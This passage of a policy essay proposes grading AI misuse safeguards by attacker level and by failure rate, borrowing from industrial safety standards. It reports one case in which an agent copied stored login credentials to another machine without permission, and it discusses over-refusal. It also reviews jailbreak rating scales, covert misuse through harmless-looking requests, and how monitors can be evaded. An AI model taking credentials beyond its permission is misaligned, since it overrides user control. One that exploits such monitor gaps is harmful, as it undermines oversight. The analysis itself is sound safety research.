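The disagreement in June would also have been about capability gain. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so its capability gain would be zero and the other three axes wouldn't matter. An official who thought Fable 5 would find more in harder code would give the technique a higher score. The scale would not have settled this disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to a question both sides could test by running the technique on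 harder code and comparing the results with other models' results.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scales, each from 0 to 3:

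| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable of cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
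| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on queries, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scales measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a useless jailbreak can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

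For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Tom's Hardware points out that attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the capability gain would be zero unless the model did it better. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. Developers should handle it under their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

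The two scales have nearly the same four axes, and both measure capability gain against a baseline that rises as other tools improve. Tom's Hardware calls them strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. Some influence from Anthropic would be unsurprising, since it is a founding member of the Forum and had announced in June that it was drafting its scale with Google and Microsoft, also founding members.

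Anthropic's draft and the Forum's scheme differ mainly in how they rate a jailbreak that is public and easy to use but gives attackers only a little help. In Anthropic's draft, high scores on the other axes can make up for a low capability gain as long as it isn't zero. The Forum's scheme limits this with a ceiling. The ceiling seems right for a jailbreak that saves an attacker a few minutes, but it could underrate a small gain available to thousands of people, which could do more harm than a large gain that only a single expert can use.

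Anthropic and the Forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the model's output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A completely jailbroken weak model may be as capable as its unprotected version and still be no better than free tools. This jailbreak would fit both 0 and 3 on the scale as Tom's Hardware describes it. Capability gain acts as a ceiling, which suggests that the Forum would want a 0, but the definition would be clearer if it specified this.

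The Forum advises against relying on Version 1.0 yet. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks.

An older kind of score shows what happens without capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* comes from a bug bounty programme for AI models. It calculates

score = 10 × (0.25 *V* + 0.15 *M* + 0.3 *R* + 0.3 *F*),

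where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *F* how faithfully the answers fulfil the request. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity, so it scores 6.95. If another jailbreak worked perfectly on every subject but only on the single most capable model, it would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65. The second could be far more dangerous. 0DIN's score is useful for finding weaknesses that many products share, but it would be a poor guide to whether a government should intervene.

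### Rating a break and rating a system

Both new scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of individual software flaws. A plant operator can't work out a whole zone's IEC security level from one flaw's CVSS score. Similarly, the severity of one jailbreak doesn't show what level of attacker a model withstands.

Suppose experts work on one model for 2,000 hours before they find a jailbreak, which unlocks nearly everything. They find five jailbreaks of a second model within an hour, but each unlocks only one minor behaviour. The first model's jailbreak may well be rated more severe than any of the second's, even though the first model's safeguards withstood far more effort. A model that nobody has tested has no rated jailbreaks, however weak its safeguards are.

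A moving baseline makes severity even less suitable as a grade for safeguards. In the Log4Shell example, the rating falls to zero without any improvement in the safeguard. It could also fall because a competitor released a poorly protected model. Anthropic avoids this in its CB-2 weapons threshold by comparing models with those of 2023. But a current baseline makes sense for a single jailbreak, because a developer gains little by rushing to block an answer that any scanner would give.

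A severity scale could still improve a claim about a system by defining what counts as a successful attack. The developer in the earlier example could state that eight testers with 80 hours each found no jailbreak above a certain severity. That severity should be based only on the scores for capability gain and breadth. If it also included discoverability, a jailbreak that took the testers all 80 hours to find would be rated less severe because it was hard to find, and might not count as a success.

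A rating also doesn't determine what anyone should do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other software security tools, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. SSVC is used to decide how to respond, such as whether to repair the flaw immediately or wait. The June dispute was about this kind of decision. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The promise doesn't commit governments to a rating below which they would leave a model on the market.

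### Who scores a jailbreak, and who hears about it first?

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison that supported its case for restoring Fable 5. The comparison could still be right, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat it. But publishing the report might teach people the technique, so only a small group can check the comparison.

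CAISI is a natural candidate to score jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised government partners early access to important new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and the chance to test new safeguards independently. The public could learn more from this arrangement if CAISI published its own score on each axis. Those scores would reveal much less about a technique than the full report would.

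Outside scorers have interests too. According to AI Central, Amazon is Anthropic's largest financial backer and main cloud provider, and sells competing AI models that the export controls didn't affect. A researcher hoping for a reward or publicity might prefer a high score. It would help if the developer and an outsider scored each jailbreak separately and reported any disagreement axis by axis.

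A rating is useful only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, although the companies can usually fix them once they know. They want a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago, in which whoever finds a flaw commonly tells the maker first and allows time to fix it before publishing.

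In June, Amazon's chief executive instead took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. AI Central reports that at least five other companies contacted officials on 11 and 12 June. When Anthropic responded to the order, it had only verbal evidence from the government and a report that it believed was the basis for the decision, though it wasn't certain.

Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. This should help with cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, the only ones the HackerOne programme covers. But a technique may also work on other companies' models, and a researcher who reports it to Anthropic can't be sure that those companies will hear about it, whereas a shared channel could alert all of them.

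Publication deadlines would be harder to copy from ordinary software. They put pressure on slow companies, but publishing a jailbreak makes it more dangerous and gives it the highest discoverability score on both scales. If researchers never publish, though, a company can ignore them with few consequences. A shared reporting body could keep the technique secret and announce only its severity, the company responsible and how many days the fix is overdue.

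## Where does grading by attacker break down for AI?

IEC 62443 describes an attacker who brings certain skills and resources to one particular plant. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can use the model to make up for skills they lack, get a jailbreak from a stranger, and switch to another model if the first one refuses. Each of these makes it harder to say what a security level means.

### When the model supplies the skill

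An AI model that explains an unfamiliar controller could turn an SL 2 attacker, who has only generic skills, into an SL 3 attacker. Under the German railway guideline, know-how from a model could raise a vandal's preliminary level from 2 to 3 without any other change in the vandal or the railway.

How far models do this in practice depends on the subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of those 77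 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is plausible, and a tenfold one very unlikely, for novices using models that are now more than a year old. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching.

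The gain looks much larger for biology done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. The models seem to have helped more with knowledge than with manual skill.

Hacking takes hardly any manual skill, and the evidence on it has changed quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tools mostly made no significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones.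 On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Safeguards slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that carries out computer tasks itself, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people instructing it used no meaningful knowledge of hacking. This was not a randomised trial, and the target systems had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack. RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, so we can't tell which change mattered more. But the result makes the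 2025 trial a poor guide to what novices can do now, because an agent can do the work for them.

Some evidence also comes from real attackers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude supplied the missing expertise. These records are better evidence of uplift than most incident reports because they show what the attacker asked for and what the agent did.

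Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for about 8% of the variation. The true correlation could be stronger, because the study covers only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may have escaped notice. Even so, a security level based on the attacker's hacking skill would have been a poor guide to which of these accounts were dangerous.

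The best reply is to separate skill at jailbreaking from skill at hacking or biology. An attacker has to get past the safeguard before the model will help, so they can't use the model's knowledge of viruses until then. The safeguard's level can therefore describe the attacker's jailbreaking skill, time, money and access, while the assessment of uplift covers knowledge of viruses.

I think this mostly works, but another model might also help with the jailbreaking. OpenAI already uses AI attackers to test its models, and outsiders can build their own. Anyone who reports that eight testers failed for 80 hours should therefore state which AI tools the testers had, and somebody should repeat the test when better tools come out.

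### One expert and thousands of users

A safeguard that takes an expert 80 hours to break holds back novices only until somebody shares the jailbreak. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a way to calculate what sharing changes. They treat safeguards as a delay. If a harmful project needs *r* requests and the person makes *Q* useful requests a day, it takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes

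*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*),

where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past them. In an invented example, a project needs 300 requests at 5 a day, which is 60 days, and the safeguards add 120. Someone who is willing to spend 100 days on the project would give up before finishing. If a published jailbreak reduces the extra time to almost nothing, the same person finishes with 40 days to spare.

The developer can respond by fixing the weakness, so how well the model is protected depends on both how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly they are fixed. If outsiders take 30 days on average to find a jailbreak, the developer takes 10 days to fix it, and the next search starts only then, outsiders have a working jailbreak for 10 days in every 40, or 25% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak or halving the time it takes to fix one would each reduce this to about 14%, and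 faster fixes may be cheaper.

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case works on both. It keeps testers searching for jailbreaks after release, buys jailbreaks on the black market once a novice could afford them, and updates its models every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to respond within one month, by restricting access if necessary, so it can act in time.

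These figures come from what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month response time was chosen arbitrarily. The three-month figure also depends on the novice's project being slow. Clymer and colleagues say that one month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Claude Code solved each of RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour, so a developer could fix a jailbreak the next morning and still be too late for some attacks. Patching therefore restores much more of the gap between experts and novices for a weapon that takes months to build than for a hack that takes a few hours.

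Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the developer to notice, because the developer can read public forums and thousands of people using the same jailbreak leave similar records in its logs. A jailbreak sold privately to five buyers is harder to notice and may last longer. A fix may stop only the version the developer knows about, as Anthropic acknowledged after blocking Amazon's technique. The time to close a jailbreak should therefore be measured until its obvious variations also fail.

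### Switching to a weaker model

A weak password on one gas platform doesn't help an intruder attack another, but someone who wants malware can use whichever capable model is easiest to break. If one model withstands 800 hours of expert work and an equally capable one withstands 8, the public is protected by only 8 hours of work, even if the first model is improved to withstand 8,000.

FAR.AI's results show that the cost of a jailbreak already differs greatly between commercial models. For models with open weights, which anyone can download, the cost may be close to zero. In a July working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) says that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are widely available, and that removing the refusals reduces a model's ability very little. A developer can't patch or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded.

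Safeguards on closed models still matter mainly because closed models are more capable. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models in his comparison, have historically been around six months to a year behind. This estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so the lag in biology or hacking could be quite different. He also notes that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, compete with the leading models on some tasks.

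Claude Code could solve RAND's challenges in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six months to a year, a model that anyone can download would become able to solve them roughly between October 2026 and April 2027. After that, even perfect safeguards on Claude would do little to keep these particular skills from a determined attacker.

A level for one model is still useful for capabilities that weaker or unprotected models don't yet have, but it loses its value as they catch up. A claim that a model meets a level should therefore name the capability being protected and expire when an unprotected model can do the same. A six-month delay before that happens could help a lot if software companies use it to fix vulnerabilities that the new model can find. It would help less in biology if nobody used the time to improve screening or prepare treatments.

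Safeguards also still have some value against casual misuse after the lead has gone. Rescorla points out that people who run open-weight models have to supply their own computing power, and a bored teenager may not bother. Developers should be wary of using a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to drop their own, because if they all did this, every model would offer as little protection as the weakest one.

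### Harm from harmless-looking requests

All the effort figures so far measure how long it takes to get answers that a model should refuse. But an attacker may be able to get what they need from answers the model has no obvious reason to refuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of misuse.

They needed questions on which a capable model would really help an attacker, so they generated 4,800 candidates and filtered them. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a model with safety training refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The researchers then measured how often an attacker ended up with the right answer to the biology questions:

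| Model | Asked directly | Best of four ordinary jailbreaks | Best result from harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 had the best refusals of these models and resisted ordinary jailbreaks well, but the attacker still got half of the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions directly, the harmless-looking requests offered no advantage over a jailbreak. A developer that improves refusals may therefore push attackers towards requests that its tests don't count as attacks.

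The percentages probably overstate the practical danger. The questions are multiple choice, so some correct answers come from guessing, and choosing the right option is much easier than making a weapon. The answer key is also based on agreement between models, which could make the same mistake. Comparing the columns is still useful because they all use the same questions. The attacker gained less on the cybersecurity questions.

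Detecting these requests one at a time is difficult. Brown and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a harmful request above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard detector scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.60 on the harmless-looking requests. After training on examples of each, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could consider a user's most suspicious requests together. An attacker who adapted to this monitoring could still cause many more false alarms. The method also assumes that the developer knows which requests come from the same person, so using several accounts would weaken it, although opening them takes effort and may look suspicious.

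Attacker grading can handle this if testers are given a harmful project, choose their own requests, and succeed when they end up with what they need, even if the model never gives a forbidden answer. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, designed a benchmark for novice hackers around eight such tasks. Under this criterion, GPT-5's low score on direct questions would not earn it a high level. The test would be harder to run than one with 50 separate requests, because somebody has to judge whether the assembled result is useful.

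### Is it practical to stop sophisticated users at all?

Rescorla doubts that any of these repairs would be enough, writing that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." The same abilities serve legitimate and harmful purposes, users can phrase a request in endless ways, and he doesn't expect jailbreaking to become hard soon, if ever. Even if hosted models became hard to break, these users could turn to open-weight ones. He recommends concentrating on what happens after the model has helped, for example by restricting dangerous materials, detecting suspicious synthesis orders, and securing hospitals, power systems and widely used software.

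The usual reply is that a model can sometimes fail, as long as the developer catches the user before they have had enough help. Suppose a weapons project needs 150 requests and a monitor has a 3% chance of detecting each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of detecting the user at some point is 1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 99%, so a monitor too weak to be useful as a filter could still be quite good at catching people. The developer can then ban the user and inform the police, and an identity check makes it harder for the user to return under another name.

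The calculation is fragile, though. If five requests are enough, the probability of noticing the user falls to 14%. If 200 people try, about two of them will complete all 150 requests unnoticed. An adaptive attacker may also find a kind of request that the monitor always misses. The chances of catching each request are then not independent, and the 99% figure is of little use.

False alarms limit how freely a developer can ban users. If 100 of a million users are harmful, a monitor that flags 80% of harmful users and 5% of harmless ones will flag 80 harmful users and about 50,000 harmless ones. Someone has to check these cases before the developer bans anyone, which gives a fast attacker time to act.

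Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It banned the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, and has since added real-time blocking on its most capable models and a programme that gives verified defenders access to riskier functions. Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 as evidence that providers can act against accounts even when individual requests look plausible. But Guru and colleagues report that the group behind it had compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries, so the bans may have prevented further harm but came too late for those targets. The study also can't show how many similar users Anthropic missed.

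The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this, but the rise is not evidence that bans were driving the more dangerous users away.

Rescorla seems right about states and other attackers who have their own experts, can run open-weight models and need only occasional help from a better model. The reply is more convincing for a small group that depends on a leading hosted model for months, because the developer has another chance to notice the group every week. The two positions also differ less than they seem to, since Rescorla accepts that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective.

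An AI security level should apply to the whole service, including its monitoring, identity checks and staff, because the same model could achieve a higher level on a closely monitored service than on one that anyone can use anonymously. IEC 62443 similarly grades the installed system, so a locked control room can compensate for a controller without separate user accounts. Controls on dangerous materials also reduce the risk, but a developer shouldn't claim a higher level because of them, as it doesn't run them and can't ensure that they work.

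### Which objections defeat the template?

Two of the objections defeat attacker grading for some purposes. Once people can do the same harm with an open-weight model, no level for a hosted model can show that the public is safe from that harm, however the developer words the claim. Rescorla's argument also rules out a credible equivalent of SL 4 for a model that is open to the public. A state can wait for open-weight models to catch up or use its own experts, and nobody has shown that any safeguard can withstand a state attacker. A scale for misuse safeguards should probably stop below that level, because no developer could support such a grade with evidence.

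The other three leave the template usable but change how to assign the levels:

| Objection | Change to the level |
|---|---|
| The model supplies the skill | Specify the attacker's jailbreaking skill and AI tools, and repeat the test as the tools improve |
| One person's jailbreak serves thousands | Base the level on the most capable person likely to share a jailbreak, and add a maximum time for closing it |
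| Harmless-looking requests add up to harm | Count completed projects across all of a person's conversations, not forbidden answers |

No single developer can solve the problem of attackers switching between hosted models, but the template can still work. If every hosted model with a given capability had to meet the same minimum level, an attacker would gain much less by switching. The minimum would have to depend on the model's capability rather than the developer's market share, because a developer with a small share could otherwise supply everyone the others had refused.

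## Which refusals belong under failure rates, and how would the two scales work together?

A parent who asks an assistant how much paracetamol a child can take is not wording the question to get past a safeguard, so a level that describes an attacker would not help here. If one such answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong this month, the developer can expect a similar rate next month.

A failure belongs under a failure rate if the mix of requests that cause it would stay much the same wherever the safeguard's weak points were. The user's intention is a less reliable test, because some people who don't want to harm others still keep trying different wordings to find one that works.

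### Failures without an attacker

Harmful answers to ordinary users are the clearest case for using a failure rate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and had an automatic grader check the new answers. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break the harassment policy. OpenAI tested the method by forecasting an older model's failure rates and comparing them with the real ones. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

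This is good evidence about people who behave like past users but provides little evidence about attackers, because every conversation in the sample took place before anyone could study the new model. Very low rates also depend heavily on the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 10 false flags per 100,000, more than the 8.6 in the forecast.

Refusals during a mental health crisis are harder to classify. OpenAI predicted that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all answers. Most conversations have nothing to do with mental health, so the failure rate among people who need help must be higher, but the forecast doesn't show by how much. Someone who wants to hurt themselves may also spend an hour rewording a refused question. They are searching for a weakness, though without malice, so a developer needs to test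 the model against a persistent user as well as measure a failure rate. OpenAI runs such a test, in which simulated users adapt over long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance.

Accidental disclosure mostly concerns agents. In one case inside OpenAI, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. Nobody had attacked the model. OpenAI predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will take seriously unwanted actions, such as uploading private data to unapproved services, more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. If an outsider hides instructions in a document to make an agent leak data, the disclosure is not accidental, and the developer needs an attacker level for it.

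*Wrongful refusals* correspond to a plant's false trips, in which a safety system shuts down healthy equipment. A SIL limits only dangerous failures, so a valve that closed every day for no reason could still meet SIL 3. Similarly, a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful answers. Developers therefore need a separate limit on wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their monitors, the share of harmless biology requests that were not wrongly refused rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, so reporting only one of these changes would be misleading.

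Refusing isn't always the safe choice, either. On the gas platform, engineers know in advance that the riser valve should close, but whether an assistant should refuse depends on the situation. If a child has just swallowed bleach and the assistant declines to discuss poisons, the refusal is a dangerous failure.

### One failure in a million

An assistant that handles a billion conversations a week and fails dangerously in one in a million would have 1,000 dangerous failures a week, or about one every ten minutes. Großmann (2026) argues for this reason in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that making individual failures rare does not solve the problem in practice.

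The rate can also make the assistant look safer than it is. One in a million is a tenth of the lowest failure probability in the SIL 4 range. But if all 1,000 failures are mishandled crises, and one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, then the assistant fails in 1,000 of a million crises, or one in 1,000, which is only SIL 2. The developer should divide the number of failures by the number of conversations in which that kind of failure could happen.

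This also reduces the amount of testing needed. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or 250,000 hours of reading if a clinician needs five minutes per conversation. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 crises takes about 3,000 crisis conversations without a failure, or 250 hours of reading.

The same arithmetic applies to wrongful refusals. If the assistant has a billion conversations a week and wrongly refuses in one of every 1,000, users miss out on help they should have had in a million conversations a week. Most of these users will be mildly annoyed, but some may have needed an answer urgently.

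### AILuminate's two grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, already grades ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance separately. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft version of this grading. Each system first answers 1,200 prompts on twelve kinds of harm, such as violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm. The testers then apply publicly known jailbreaks to the same prompts and grade the new answers on the same scale. The *resilience gap* is the drop in the share of safe answers.

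That share fell from an average of 79.89% to 60.07% across 39 text models. Every model's score fell, and 35 models fell at least one grade on the five-grade scale, including six that fell two. Goel and colleagues tested only models with open weights and did not name them.

MLCommons describes the first grade as performance with a naive, non-adversarial user. But all the prompts ask about something hazardous, so the 79.89% safe-response rate doesn't apply to everyday questions.

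The size of the gap is uncertain, and part of it may come from the judge rather than the models, because the judge was a language model that made many mistakes. In a check that used jailbreak prompts, it rated 17.1% of the harmful answers safe and 29.7% of the harmless ones unsafe. At those rates, a model that gave only safe answers would score about 70%. The average without jailbreaks was above 70%, so the judge must have been more accurate on the plain prompts. If the error rates do apply to the jailbreak results, the measured 60.07% corresponds to about 81% truly safe answers.

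The jailbreak grade is also an average over all the attacks, whereas an attacker can choose the best one. Suppose a tester tries 20 jailbreaks, of which 19 never work and one always does. The model gives safe answers 95% of the time, but anyone who knows the one that works gets whatever they ask for. Goel and colleagues don't offer the grade as an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

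Every attack in the benchmark is a single message. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attack success rates in single messages and longer conversations for 15 models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% in single messages to 24.68% in longer conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models, and some models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that interest would not easily explain differences in both directions.

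AILuminate shows that a developer can report an ordinary grade and a jailbreak grade side by side, and that a good result on the first doesn't guarantee a good result on the second. The jailbreak grade is still a failure rate under a fixed set of attacks, and it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the model can withstand. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, but in February it published a classification of attacks, which it expressly said was not a benchmark release.

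### How industry combines the scales

Plant engineers have had to combine safety and security for longer. The technical report IEC TR 63069 (IEC, 2019) gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is a *security environment*, an area in which "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers establish the environment, and safety engineers then analyse breakdowns inside it.

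In *IEC TR 63069*, a message written shortly before the technical report of that name was published, Ladkin (2019) objects that safety engineers are told to assume that security is assured, while nobody has to check whether the security analysis is complete. He prefers the definition of a security environment from ETSI, a European standards body, which ties the environment to an explicit list of threats, so engineers can see which attacks the plant may not withstand. He developed the criticism in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020).

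Ladkin's objection applies to AI. A measured failure rate holds only while few people have a working jailbreak. A developer who publishes the rate should therefore also publish the claim about attackers that it depends on, and review the rate when that claim fails.

Other documents keep the two analyses separate but connect them. The OPC Foundation's safety specification does not cover attacks, but it requires a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the finished application. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) proposes that safety and security specialists work independently and meet at fixed *synchronisation points*. For an AI service, they would naturally meet when a new jailbreak is found or the model changes.

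A draft European standard for machinery, prEN 50742, goes further and defines *safety-related security levels* (SRSLs), which *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) summarises. SRSL 0 requires no security measures, for example because the machine is isolated. SRSL 1 covers accidents and low-effort interference, SRSL 2 moderately capable attackers, and SRSL 3 sophisticated ones. SRSL 4 is for critical machines with very high exposure. The level depends on what could happen if someone corrupted a safety function and also describes who might do so, but it doesn't replace the function's failure rate.

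Beuster and colleagues also measured how the added protection affected capacity and delay. One radio channel could serve eight ordinary wireless sensors, but only four with the safety protocol and two once each message also carried a code proving it was genuine. Delay matters because a safety controller stops the machine if a message arrives too late. At SRSL 3, the slowest message took about 77 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 59 over a private 5G network. With a hypothetical limit of 65 milliseconds, the Wi-Fi delay would have stopped a healthy machine. Security added little to these delays, but the example shows why engineers have to check for false trips whenever they change a protective system.

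Nuclear plants separate accidents from attacks most clearly. In a *probabilistic safety analysis*, engineers estimate how often combinations of broken equipment, human error and events such as earthquakes would damage the reactor. For attacks, the authorities define a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers the plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and help from insiders. The plant must meet this standard however unlikely an attack seems, and inspectors test the guards with mock attacks. In the United States, operators don't have to defend their plants against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. A company that runs an AI service could draw a similar line.

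The two analyses still need coordination, because a locked door that keeps intruders out may also delay a technician in an emergency. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), a proposal for designing industrial systems that are both dependable and secure, cites IEC 62859, a standard on coordinating safety and cybersecurity in nuclear plants' control systems.

### Trusted access as a kind of zone

IEC 62443 lets a plant owner set different security levels for different zones. AI developers have begun to do something similar with *trusted access*, which lets users who verify their identity do more than the public can.

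OpenAI runs two such programmes. Trusted Access for Cyber lets verified defenders use GPT-5.6 to analyse malware, confirm vulnerabilities and test patches on systems they have permission to work on. They must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations. Both programmes keep the monitoring and still prohibit the most dangerous kinds of help.

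These tiers reduce wrongful refusals without opening the riskier functions to everyone. If OpenAI's monitors flag an account for work that looks risky but may be legitimate, the company can invite the user to apply for trusted access instead of banning them.

The identity check between two tiers works like a conduit between zones, and attackers may find it easier to get through than the model's safeguards. If a criminal can buy a verified account for $500, reaching the functions in that tier costs $500, even if a jailbreak of the public tier costs $50,000. The tiers are also less separate than the zones of a plant because the same model often serves several tiers, so a jailbreak found in one may work in the others.

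### An invented deployment

The following company and all its figures are invented. It opens an assistant on 1 November 2026 with three tiers:

- The public tier handles 10 million conversations a week and blocks requests to develop ways of breaking into systems.
- The professional tier serves 20,000 verified security workers, who have 200,000 conversations a week and may look for and test vulnerabilities in systems they are authorised to examine.
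- The internal tier is for 500 employees, whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a week in a closed network, with the cyber classifiers switched off.

The company considers three harms: a dangerous answer in a crisis, disclosure of private data, and help with a cyberattack. It starts with ordinary use and works backwards from the harm it will tolerate, as plant engineers do for a SIL. It expects 10,000 crisis conversations a week in the public tier and will tolerate at most 10 dangerous answers, so the limit is 1 in 1,000. It keeps the same limit in the other tiers, because a security worker's crisis is just as serious.

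| Failure in ordinary use | Public limit | Professional limit | Internal limit | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer in a crisis | 1 in 1,000 crises | 1 in 1,000 crises | 1 in 1,000 crises | 3,000 crisis conversations read by clinicians, no failures |
| Private data sent to the wrong place | 1 in 1 million conversations | 1 in 1 million conversations | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 3 million automated trials with made-up data (30,000 for internal), no failures |
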